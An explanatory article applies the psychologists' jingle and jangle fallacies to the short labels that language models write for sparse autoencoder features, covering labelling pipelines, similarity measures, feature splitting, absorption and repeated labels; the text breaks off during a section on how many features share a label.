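# Jingle and jangle fallacies in natural-language labels for language-model features

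## What are the jingle and jangle fallacies, and how do model features get their labels?

The jingle fallacy is inferring that two things are the same because they share a label, and the jangle fallacy is inferring that two things are different because their labels differ. Both terms come from educational and psychological testing, where one test may have "intelligence" in its title and another "achievement", and readers cannot tell from the titles whether the tests measure two abilities or one.

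The same problem now arises with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To study how a model produces its output, researchers split its internal activity into thousands or millions of components called features. At first, each feature is identified only by a number. A person or, far more often, a second language model then looks at the texts on which the feature is active and writes a short description, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", which becomes the feature's label. People search for and count features by label and draw conclusions about the model from what they find, so they can make both of the psychologists' errors.

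### Two errors about names

The psychologist Kelley (1927) paired the terms "jingle" and "jangle" in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, a book about school tests. "Jingle" was the older term and came from a Professor Aikins, whom the educational psychologist Edward Thorndike had quoted in 1904. Kelley reports that Thorndike illustrated it with the phrase "college student", which covers men and women, full-time and part-time students, residents and people taking extension courses, and undergraduates and graduates. The phrase sounds the same every time, "and thus we come to treat it as a single concept", although the people it covers may have too little in common to justify that.

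Kelley coined "jangle" for the use of two different-sounding words to cover the same basic situation. Kelley's example was "intelligence" and "achievement", terms that schools then used daily. Kelley estimated that at least 90 per cent of what general intelligence tests measured was the same as what general achievement tests measured. Schools nevertheless divided a pupil's achievement age by the pupil's mental age and treated the quotient as a fact about the child. On Kelley's estimate, any such judgement has to rest on the 10 per cent that the two do not share, and the tests were too crude to measure so small a part. Kelley advised that a quotient of 140 probably stood for a true value between 110 and 120. The 90 per cent figure is approximate, and Kelley said that a proper answer would have to compare individual tests, stating, for example, how much of reading test A is the same as intelligence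 test B.

*Fifty Psychological and Psychiatric Terms to Avoid* (Lilienfeld, Sauvigné and colleagues, 2015) gives a later and clearer example of each fallacy, both involving anxiety. The jingle example is the word "anxiety", which many authors use both for trait anxiety, a standing tendency to worry, and for trait fear, a tendency to react strongly to immediate threats. Lilienfeld and colleagues cite a 2011 review by Sylvers and colleagues as evidence against treating these as one trait, because measures of the two correlate only modestly and the two dispositions have separable causes. The jangle example is "repression-sensitization", a supposed dimension of personality whose correlates researchers examined in dozens of studies in the 1960s. In 1984 Watson and Clark showed that it was essentially identical to trait anxiety, so two literatures had developed on the same trait under different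 names.

Researchers could find both errors only by comparing the measures themselves, not their names. Even then, correlations need careful interpretation because tests are noisy. Kelley discusses an arithmetic test with a reliability of about 0.6 within a single school grade. Reliability is roughly how well a test agrees with a second version of itself, so two tests of exactly the same ability, each with that reliability, should correlate at only about 0.6. A modest correlation alone therefore does not prove that two scales measure different things. For fear and anxiety, much of the evidence for a difference comes from their separable causes.

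Sources disagree somewhat about what the fallacies are. Lilienfeld and colleagues define them as errors of naming, either using one name for different constructs or using different names for one construct. (A construct is the property that a test or scale is supposed to measure.) Kelley places the mistake a step later, in what people infer from the names. The words sound different, "and thus we treat them as though they were different in truth". A more recent psychology article, *Overarching Principles for the Organization of Socioemotional Constructs*, is closer to Kelley's view. It describes jingle fallacies as cases where tools "are assumed to measure the same construct" but do not.

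Kelley's version is the better one for model features. A college can count full-time residents and extension students together as "college students" for the fire regulations, but it would be a mistake to apply a finding about the residents to the extension students just because they share that heading. Kelley also accepted using two near-synonyms to draw a fine distinction, as long as nobody exaggerated the distinction. With millions of features and labels of a few words each, some features are bound to share a label. This becomes a jingle fallacy only when somebody infers from the shared label that the features are the same.

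Psychologists have not got rid of the problem in the century since. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, an article in the same journal, proposes using large language models to place psychological constructs in a shared semantic space, where overlaps would show up, and having experts deliberate over the results. In research on model features, by contrast, language models already write the names.

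### What a feature is

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, its activity vector. Studying these numbers one at a time works badly because a single unit, or neuron, can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that was active on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. A likely reason for this is that models represent more things than they have neurons, so they spread each thing over many neurons as a direction in the space of activity vectors.

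A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. Researchers train it to take in an activity vector, switch on a few features out of a large stock, and rebuild the original vector from those few. It has two halves. The encoder decides how active each feature is:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder adds the active features back together:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

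Here x is the activity vector, a list of D numbers, and i is the number of a feature, running from 1 to F, the size of the dictionary (the set of features that one autoencoder has learned). The encoder weights wᵢ are also a list of D numbers. The product wᵢ · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results, so it is large when x points in the same direction as wᵢ. The bias bᵢ is a single number that raises or lowers the value wᵢ · x must exceed for the feature to become active. ReLU turns negative results into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result, fᵢ(x), is the activation of feature i on that token. In the decoder, dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, the vector it contributes when it is active. Σᵢ means a sum over all features, c is a constant vector that the decoder always adds, and x̂ is the reconstruction.

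For example, suppose the activity vector is x = (2, 1) and the dictionary has three features. Feature 1 has weights (1, 0) and bias −0.5, which gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Feature 2 has weights (0, 1) and bias −1.5, which gives −0.5, and ReLU sets this to zero. Feature 3 has weights (−1, 0) and no bias, which gives −2, and ReLU sets this to zero too. So only feature 1 is active. If its decoder direction is (1.2, 0.6) and the constant vector is zero, the reconstruction is 1.5 × (1.2, 0.6) = (1.8, 0.9), which is close to the original (2, 1).

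Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to make one quantity small, on average, over a great many activity vectors. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, it is:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term adds a penalty for every active feature, proportional to how much the feature contributes, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty keeps most features at zero on most tokens, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse".

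The dictionaries have grown quickly. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activity. No feature captures the remaining variance, up to 35 per cent, so no label describes it.

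The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. It doesn't refer to meaning, so each learned feature is a direction identified only by a number. The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, is feature 31,164,353 of the largest dictionary. About 65 per cent of the features in that dictionary were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left nearly 12 million to name.

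### How a feature gets its label

People cannot label 12 million features by hand, so a language model does most of the labelling. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 for single neurons. Bricken and colleagues applied it to sparse autoencoder features that October, and Templeton and colleagues used the same pipeline on Claude 3 Sonnet. In July 2024, the open research group EleutherAI released free labelling software, which Paulo and colleagues described in more detail in a paper that autumn. EleutherAI estimated that the software could label and score 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small older model, for about $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost around $200,000.

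To label features, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the autoencoder, and record which features are active on which tokens and how strongly. They then pick a few passages for each feature. The simplest choice is the passages with the highest activations. Templeton and colleagues illustrate their features with examples from each feature's top 20. Bricken and colleagues gave their explainer, the language model that writes the label, up to 49 examples per feature. Ten came from the top of the feature's activation range, two came from each of twelve other intervals, and five were random. The remaining ten showed the tokens that most strongly activate the feature in other contexts, so that the explainer could detect whether a feature was active on "the" only in writing about machine learning.

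The prompt has to show the explainer where in a passage the feature was active. Bills and colleagues listed the tokens one per line, each with its activation beside it. EleutherAI prints the passage as ordinary text and puts double angle brackets around the active tokens. In three of its examples, the brackets enclose "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", which a reader would probably label "idioms".

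A second kind of evidence comes from the feature's decoder direction. Researchers multiply it by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token, which gives a list of the tokens that the feature makes more likely. Sometimes this list is the only useful evidence. EleutherAI describes a feature that was active on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The explainer, Llama 3, at first found no pattern in them, but the list of promoted tokens began with "her", "she" and "herself", and the explainer revised its label to match. A label may therefore describe either the text on which a feature is active or the feature's effect on the output, and the wording does not always make clear which.

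The explainer then receives instructions for writing the label. Bricken and colleagues showed their explainer, Claude 2, eight worked examples by humans and asked it to be succinct and not to cite particular tokens. EleutherAI tried having the explainer reason first, by listing a few interesting tokens and describing what the passages shared. This did little to improve quality and tended to make labels vaguer. The choice of passages mattered more. Labels written from the strongest activations alone were too narrow, while labels written from a sample of the whole range worked better for weaker activations. Labels in EleutherAI's tests were about 30 tokens long, or roughly a sentence. Another language model, the judge, usually scores the label by trying to use it to predict where the feature is active.

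Researchers store the labels in databases. The best-known public one is Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each feature of many open models. Each page shows the feature's label with example passages, the tokens the feature promotes and other statistics. EleutherAI planned to upload its own labels there so that outsiders could look for cases where they fail. Visitors can also search for features by typing in a word, but the search results show only the labels, and visitors have to open a feature's page to see the evidence.

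People still label features by hand when there are few of them or when the stakes for a particular feature are high. Bricken and colleagues had one team member examine 162 units without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The annotator looked at the tokens each unit promoted and at passages from its whole range of activation, formed an interpretation, and then rated how well each piece of evidence fitted it. The passages covered the whole range because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at the strongest examples. The annotator could form no hypothesis about the median neuron, but formed a confident, specific one about the median stretch of a feature's range. EleutherAI compared machine labels for 350 features with one person's labels for 35 and found them similar. This is encouraging, but 35 features and one labeller are weak evidence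 that millions of labels can be trusted.

Even a good label describes some of a feature's activations better than others. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, but its weaker ones include references to other bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations without choosing between them, including that the model uses weak activation for related ideas and that the researchers' interpretation is slightly wrong.

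The procedure also labels each feature separately. The explainer is given the passages for one feature, but not the labels of neighbouring features or any name another dictionary already has for the same thing. This makes both fallacies easy to commit, as two examples show. The examples use real features from the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues, but the labels and analysts are invented.

Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data, such as an image, as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of 512 features has one feature for such strings. The dictionary of 4,096 has three, which are active on different tokens in these strings, and one of the three is active on single digits. Suppose that an explainer labels all three "base64 strings". An analyst searches for the phrase, takes the top result, sets that feature to zero throughout and reports that the model is now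 running without its representation of base64. The report is wrong, because the other two features are still active on tokens that the first never covered. The analyst has committed the jingle fallacy by treating three features as one because they share a label. The label was accurate, and it would have been good enough for someone who only wanted to know where in the dictionary to look for base64.

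The jangle fallacy could arise with the feature in the same dictionary that is active on Hebrew script. Bricken and colleagues found a counterpart in the dictionary of a second run, and the activations of the two correlate at 0.92. Suppose the explainer labels the first "Hebrew text" but labels the second "Jewish religious writing", because the passages it receives for the second happen to come mostly from prayer books. An analyst who compares only the two lists of labels would report that one run learned a script and the other a subject. Checking the activations would have suggested that the two features are very similar. A correlation of 0.92 still leaves some difference between them, as Kelley's 90 per cent did between intelligence and achievement, so whether they count as one feature depends on the analyst's rule for sameness.

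## When do two features count as the same thing?

Both fallacies are mistakes about sameness, so nobody can diagnose them without first choosing a rule for when two features count as the same (an identity criterion). For example, the activations of the two Hebrew-script features correlate at 0.92. If features count as the same when their correlation is above 0.9, these are one feature, and anyone who infers two from their different labels commits the jangle fallacy. If the threshold is 0.95, they are two features and there is no fallacy. Both conclusions are consistent with the data.

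A rule for deciding whether two features are the same must specify which properties to compare, then how similar they must be. A feature has a direction, a pattern of activation across texts and an effect on the model's output, and two features can match in one of these but differ in another.

### Three measures of similarity

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define a measure for each respect. ("SAE" is short for sparse autoencoder, and "latent" is their word for one of its features.) Decoder similarity compares the vectors that two features add to the reconstruction:

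decoder similarity = dᵢ · dⱼ

Here dᵢ and dⱼ are the decoder directions of features i and j, rescaled to length 1. Their dot product is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

Activation similarity compares where the features are active, and how strongly:

activation similarity = E[fᵢ fⱼ] / √(E[fᵢ²] E[fⱼ²])

Here fᵢ and fⱼ are the two features' activations on a token, and E is the average over all tokens in a body of text. Suppose one feature's activations on four tokens are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the other's are 1, 2, 0 and 0. The average product is 1 and both average squares are 1.25, so the similarity is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Activations are never negative, so the measure runs from 0, for features that are never active on the same token, to 1, for features whose activations are always in the same proportion. For rarely active features, it is close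 to an ordinary correlation.

Causal similarity compares what happens to the output when researchers remove each feature. Let g(x) be the model's output when its activity vector is x. Removing feature i changes the output by

eᵢ(x) = g(x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ) − g(x)

and the similarity is

causal similarity = E[eᵢ · eⱼ] / √(E[‖eᵢ‖²] E[‖eⱼ‖²])

This value is 1 if removing either feature always changes the output in the same way, apart from a constant factor, and −1 if the changes are always opposite.

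Suvorikova and colleagues mention agreement between labels as another kind of similarity but leave it out of their study. Label agreement cannot be the test for whether two features are the same here, because neither fallacy would then be possible.

Decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when a dictionary reconstructs the model's activity perfectly. Suppose a model's activity vector always points in one direction, u, and only its length z varies. A dictionary can reconstruct it with two features that both have direction u, one active when z is 2 or less and the other when z is above 2. Their decoder similarity is 1, but they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0. For the opposite case, suppose the activity vector is always z(u + v), where u and v are perpendicular. Two features with directions u and v, both active at strength z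 on every token, reconstruct it exactly. Their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

To apply the first case to labels, imagine that length along u corresponds to how excited a piece of writing is. One feature is then active on mildly excited text and the other on strongly excited text. An explainer might give both the same label or give each its own. Whether an analyst who trusts the labels goes wrong depends on the criterion:

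| Criterion | Similarity | Both labelled "excited text", so the analyst infers one feature | Labelled "mild excitement" and "strong excitement", so the analyst infers two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 1 | Correct | Jangle fallacy |
| Activation | 0 | Jingle fallacy | Correct |
| Causal | 0 | Jingle fallacy | Correct |

The causal similarity is 0 because the two features are never active on the same token, so wherever removing one changes the output, removing the other changes nothing. But adding each feature's direction to the same text at the same strength would produce identical outputs, because the directions are identical. So even "like effects on output" could refer either to the effects features have where they are normally active or to the effects they would have anywhere.

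Decoder similarity is also an unreliable guide to features' effects, at least in principle. If the later layers apply the same linear transformation to every activity vector, causal similarity equals activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two transformed directions. The transformation can greatly change the angle between them. For example, directions proportional to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a decoder similarity of 0.98, but if the output depends only on the second number, the two features push it in opposite directions.

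These cases are constructed, and the measures usually agree better in trained dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared features from two GPT-2 dictionaries, one with 768 features and one with 1,536. Among pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5, decoder similarity accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in activation similarity.

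*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) found larger gaps. Bal built a small artificial model whose true directions were known, trained dictionaries on it, and matched 22 true directions to dictionary features with a cosine of at least 0.90. Two of the 22 matching features in a well-trained dictionary, and 17 in a degraded one, were never active when the thing they matched was present. Some of these inactive features could still steer the model. The small model often represented two things as opposite directions along one line. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the cosine, so one dictionary feature could match both things while being active for only one. Suvorikova and colleagues' measure keeps the sign, so it would not count those pairs as alike. In GPT-2, 1 of 7 matched features was also never active when the thing it matched was present, but seven features are too few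 to estimate a rate.

Activation and causal similarity also depend on the choice of texts, because both are averages over texts. Two features might be active together throughout a collection of news reports but not in computer code. Anyone who claims that two features are the same by either measure should therefore say which texts the claim covers.

### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same model, several narrower features often replace one broad one, as three base64 features did in Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries. This is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in dictionaries for Google's open model Gemma 2 2B, using an easily checked property, the first letter of a token. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activity vectors as input, to recognise each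 letter, and then looked for matching features. In one dictionary, two features matched the probe for L, one active on tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens beginning with a capital.

Suvorikova and colleagues analyse an idealised split, in which a parent feature in one dictionary corresponds to several children in another. All the children have the parent's direction, and each is active on a separate part of the parent's tokens, at the same strength as the parent. The activation similarity between the parent and a child is then the square root of the child's share of the parent's energy (the parent's average squared activation). With four children with equal shares, each child's similarity to the parent is √(1/4) = 0.5.

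Suppose that, in a sample of 100 tokens, the parent is active at strength 1 on four tokens and each child is active at strength 1 on a different one of those four. For the parent and any child, the average product is 0.01 and the average squares are 0.04 and 0.01, so their activation similarity is 0.01 / √(0.04 × 0.01) = 0.5. Any two children have an activation similarity of 0 because they are never active on the same token. The decoder similarity is 1 for every pair of these features.

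Suppose the parent's label is "mathematics" and an explainer gives it to all four children. The label is true of each, since each is active only on mathematical text, though a narrower one would be more informative. But an analyst who uses one child to detect mathematics will miss three-quarters of it, and one who switches off a single child, like the analyst with the base64 features, will remove only a quarter of it. Both have committed the jingle fallacy. An analyst who wants to steer the model towards mathematics can correctly treat the four as one and use any of them, because they all add the same vector.

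Narrower labels carry the opposite risk. If the children are called "algebra", "geometry" and so on, an analyst may conclude that the model passes four different signals to its later layers, when in this idealised case all four features contribute the same vector. In practice, the children's directions are usually similar but not identical, so some of the difference may be real. Chanin and colleagues do not consider splitting a problem in itself. The parts are easy to find, and whether one "starts with L" feature or a pair is more useful depends on the task.

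Suvorikova and colleagues measure the share of one feature that corresponds to another, rather than giving a yes-or-no answer. They match whole dictionaries at once, distributing each feature's energy among its counterparts to minimise total dissimilarity, with a small adjustment that spreads the matches out. In the idealised split, a quarter of the parent's energy goes to each child, so the children together account for all of it even though none has an activation similarity above 0.5. The shares can also be unequal. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, two features from different training runs were both most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". About 99 per cent of one feature's energy went to the other, but this made up only 55 per cent of the other's energy. Labelling both features "parents" would hide this imbalance. Suvorikova and colleagues add that these shares do not show that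 features have the same meaning or the same effect on the output.

Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues discovered, is harder to notice. One Gemma dictionary has a feature that is active on most tokens beginning with S, so "starts with S" looks like the right label. But the feature is inactive on "short". A different feature responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", and its decoder direction includes a small component of the "starts with S" direction. This second feature is so strongly active on "short" that the small component contributes about as much first-letter information as the main feature would.

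Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by removing the "short" feature, which greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". After they took out the component matching the probe, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect.

This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so separate features for the word and the letter would both have to be active. If each contributes a vector of length 1 and the two are perpendicular, the penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that contributes the sum of the two vectors gives the same reconstruction, but the sum has length √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower and training favours the merged feature.

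Chanin and colleagues tested an autoencoder on artificial data with four known directions. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only in the presence of another. They then found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the main features are completely inactive and a single other feature dominates. They tested only first letters, so their rates may not hold for concepts like deception.

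Absorption also shows that a high average similarity can hide an exception, so anyone who cares about a particular exception has to check it directly. Suppose that one dictionary has separate features for "starts with S" and "short", while a second has absorbed the letter into its "short" feature, and that this absorption affects 10 per cent of the "starts with S" feature's energy. By Suvorikova and colleagues' formulas, the two "starts with S" features have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of √0.9, or about 0.95. They would pass almost any test of sameness, even though the second dictionary's feature never detects "short". The two "short" features have an activation similarity of 1, but their decoder similarity is only 0.71 if the word and the letter contribute equally. Removing the first dictionary's "short" feature deletes only the word, while removing the second's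 also deletes the first letter.

### What psychologists ask of a construct

Psychologists have long had to judge whether two measures capture the same thing without being able to observe that thing directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked what would justify claiming that a test measures a construct such as proneness to anxiety. In their example, scores on test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation would fit either anxiety or academic ambition.

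Further results help decide between them. Test X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It barely correlates with social class or vocational aim, which counts against the view that it measures ambition. Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the web of predictions that a theory makes about a construct. The case for the test's name gets stronger as more of these predictions hold and more rival explanations fail.

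They also held that two tests count as one only if they correlate so highly that neither has any appreciable reliable variation of its own. By that standard, a correlation of 0.92 would be enough only if the remaining variation were noise. A trained autoencoder always gives the same activation for the same text, so the remaining gap between the two Hebrew features is a real difference in when they are active. It could count as noise only if one treated the training run as part of the measuring instrument, as a psychologist treats a particular version of a test.

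Cronbach and Meehl warned that when two tests of one construct fail to correlate as expected, the result does not show whether the problem is with one of the tests or with the construct. Similarly, if two features labelled "deception" have an activation similarity of 0.1, one label may be wrong, or "deception" may cover several different things.

Nomological networks came without a practical procedure. According to Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, this was part of why Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed their method in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare all the results. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence is a lack of close agreement between measures of different traits.

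Researchers could measure deception and sarcasm in the same texts, each with both an autoencoder feature and a linear probe. If the two measures of deception disagree, treating them as one because they share a name would be a jingle fallacy. It may be a jangle fallacy to treat the deception and sarcasm features as different because of their names if they are active on nearly all the same tokens. Two features from one dictionary may resemble each other only because of how that dictionary was made, so using more than one method matters. Psychologists often neglect such checks. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validation, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

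### Is a label true, or only useful?

On a realist view, a label is right or wrong about something in the model. Borsboom and colleagues defended a strict realism about psychological tests in 2004. In Freiesleben's summary (*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, 2026), a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By the same standard, the label "deception" would be correct only if the model contains a representation of deception that causes the feature to be active. Some interpretability researchers set a similar requirement. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, under which a valid explanation of a model must refer to real entities inside it.

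An instrumentalist asks only whether a label predicts well enough for some purpose. If nearly all the texts that activate a "deception" feature are deceptive, the label is useful for finding deceptive texts, regardless of what the feature represents in the model.

For a realist, whether two "deception" features stand for the same thing is a matter of fact, and getting it wrong is an error even if it has no consequences. The realist still has to say which measure of similarity tracks that fact. For an instrumentalist, two features are the same if they are interchangeable for a given purpose. The four mathematics features are the same for steering but different for detection, and the fallacy is to apply a conclusion about one use to the other. Instrumentalism is close to Kelley's view of "college student", but it requires people to state the purpose in advance, because almost any bad label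 is useful for something.

Instrumentalism is less helpful in new situations. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that a counsellor often has to predict behaviour in circumstances where nobody knows the test's correlation, and so must rely on a general idea of anxiety. Similarly, if a "deception" label has worked well on fiction, we can't tell from that alone how the feature will behave on legal contracts. A realist who believes that the feature tracks the model's own representation of deception has a reason to expect the label to work there too, but that reason is only as good as the evidence for the representation.

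Freiesleben thinks the evidence for internal mechanisms in language models is too limited. Researchers have found mechanisms for narrow things such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, but not convincingly for complex capabilities such as reasoning. Freiesleben prefers nomological networks, which define a construct by its relations to other constructs without assuming that it exists inside the model. Borsboom objects that few psychological terms, if any, can be defined unambiguously this way. Freiesleben replies that the networks psychologists use may be too sparse, and that it is much easier to give many tests to one language model than to one person.

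Leask and colleagues tested a strong form of realism about features, the view that there is one correct list of a model's features and that a good enough dictionary would recover it. They call such a list canonical and require it to be unique, complete and made up of units that cannot be broken down further. To test for completeness, they inserted features from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in another. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart had a decoder similarity of only about 0.3. Adding features without a close counterpart tended to improve the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, because the smaller dictionary had missed some things altogether.

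Larger dictionaries have the opposite fault, because many of their features are combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features, and it rebuilt each direction from about four components on average. The components of the "Albert Einstein" feature included scientists, famous people, German things and words beginning with a capital E. To check that the components made sense, they gave GPT-4o-mini the components' labels and asked which of five features they belonged to. It was right 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. The sparsity penalty, which favours having fewer features active, could again explain this. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine features, it can have one for each combination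 and activate only one at a time.

These results are strong evidence that no dictionary in the study contains the one correct list. Something in the model may still correspond to "Einstein", because the components accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the decoder directions, and some of the rest may be specific to individual features. Leask and colleagues studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

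A weaker realism fits their findings better. There may be several good ways to divide up a model's activity, just as a country can be mapped by county or by river basin. Either map can still contain errors, and "Einstein" would still be a wrong label for a feature that is active on every German physicist. The choice of dictionary is then practical, as Leask and colleagues recommend, but whether a label fits its feature is a question of fact. Whether two features are the same is also a question of fact, once the criterion and the texts are fixed.

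Mechanistic Validity is a website that grades claims about the inner workings of neural networks. Its *Case Study* on sparse autoencoders puts most features in the lowest of five tiers, "Proposed", and says that the strongest come close to the next tier, "Causally suggestive". According to the site's *Verdicts*, a claim in the lowest tier is precise enough to test but has no causal evidence. To move up, a claim needs evidence that removing the feature changes the relevant behaviour more than removing random components of the same size.

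According to the case study, the main gaps are that researchers have not shown that a different method or training run would find the same features, and have not ruled out other labels for them. Features may therefore be properties of the dictionary rather than the model. The case study also argues that researchers rarely check whether a "deception" feature is inactive on sarcasm or fiction, and that the usual evidence for a label is circular. The label fits the texts that activate the feature most strongly because the explainer wrote it from those texts.

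The verdict deserves limited weight. The site's pages name no author or institution, and they contradict each other. *Verdicts* gives a study of modular addition as an example of the top tier, but Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* says no published paper has reached it. The case study also says nobody has compared autoencoder features with probes, but Chanin and colleagues had done so for first letters in 2024 and found that no autoencoder matched the probes' accuracy.

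The circularity objection is stronger because it follows from how explainers write labels. Scoring a label on new passages partly answers it. But if those passages include no sarcasm or fiction, a "deception" label could score well on a feature that is equally active on deception, sarcasm and fiction.

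## How does one label come to cover different features, and how often?

A label that fits one feature perfectly can fit a hundred others just as well. The usual labelling procedure does nothing to prevent this, and several of its steps make it likely.

### Causes in the labelling procedure

The explainer labels each of the three base64 features without seeing the other two, so nothing in the prompt leads it to a narrower label such as "digits in base64 strings".

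The passages in the prompt are usually the ones that activate the feature most strongly. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares two common set-ups. In one, the prompt contains the five passages on which a feature is most active, and the explainer completes a sentence that begins "the main thing this neuron does is find". In the other, the prompt contains the top 20, and the explainer describes what they have in common. Suppose one feature is active only on the Golden Gate Bridge, while another is active on San Francisco landmarks in general but most strongly on the bridge. The top five passages for both could all be about the bridge, and both features would then get the label "Golden Gate Bridge".

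Asking what the passages have in common probably also favours broad labels, because a broad description is more likely to cover all of them. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B. Neuronpedia's default label for one feature was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but the feature responds to the programming language Dart. A text about web pages, written to match the default label, did not activate the feature, whereas a text about Dart's core library activated it strongly. A label that broad would fit many other programming features just as well.

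A labelling model can also give a feature a wrong label that fits other features. In another of their examples, GPT-5 labelled a feature of Llama 3.1 8B as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Anyone who searched for features that detect such verbs would have found this one among the ones that do.

Some researchers also prompt for very short labels. The prompt in *Xetrieval* (2026), a study of features in search systems, specifies one to eight words, which leaves little room for the qualifications that separate similar features. The two set-ups that Boggust and colleagues compared produced labels with median lengths of 55 and 139 characters.

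Finally, there are far fewer familiar short phrases than features, and both people and language models tend to use stock phrases such as "plural nouns". A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a billion three-word sequences, more than enough for the 34 million features of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, but most of those sequences are nonsense.

### 722 features with 235 labels

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) counted repeated labels in the largest public collection of hand-labelled features. The labels are short descriptions that Marks and colleagues wrote for features involved in producing particular outputs, which they traced in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. McCann's version of the collection has 722 features but only 235 distinct labels. Of these features, 593 (82.1 per cent) have exactly the same label as at least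 one other, and 291 (40.3 per cent) share theirs with at least nine others.

The average label is about three words long and applies to 3.07 features, but more than half of the labels (129 of 235) occur only once, and "plural nouns" occurs 101 times. The label of a randomly picked feature applies to more than 20 features on average, because the 20 most common labels cover half of the collection.

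Some of the most frequent labels are:

| Label | Features | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 |
| promotes plural verbs | 18 | 6 |
| predicts plural verbs | 14 | 7 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 |
| "he" | 9 | 1 |

A site here is one component of one layer, such as the output of the layer's attention mechanism. Different components of the same layer count as separate sites, although McCann sometimes describes the 18 sites for "plural nouns" as 18 layers.

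Marks and colleagues could add a note to each label, and their notes show that the 101 features differ. Some "plural nouns" features are active in algebra, some in scientific writing and code, and some in several languages. Others predict particular words, such as "are" and "were". One is active mainly on nouns that are objects of prepositions, though the annotator was not sure whether that pattern was real. Only 70 features in the whole collection have notes, and 39 of those notes contain hedges such as "mostly", "mainly" or "except". The annotators evidently knew that some of their labels were incomplete, but an analyst who sees only the labels cannot tell which ones.

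McCann also measures, in bits, how far a label narrows down which feature it belongs to. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities, so picking out one feature among N takes log₂ N bits. If n features share a label, a reader who knows the label still needs another log₂ n bits. The amount that the labels resolve, on average, is therefore

resolution = log₂ N − Σₐ (nₐ / N) log₂ nₐ

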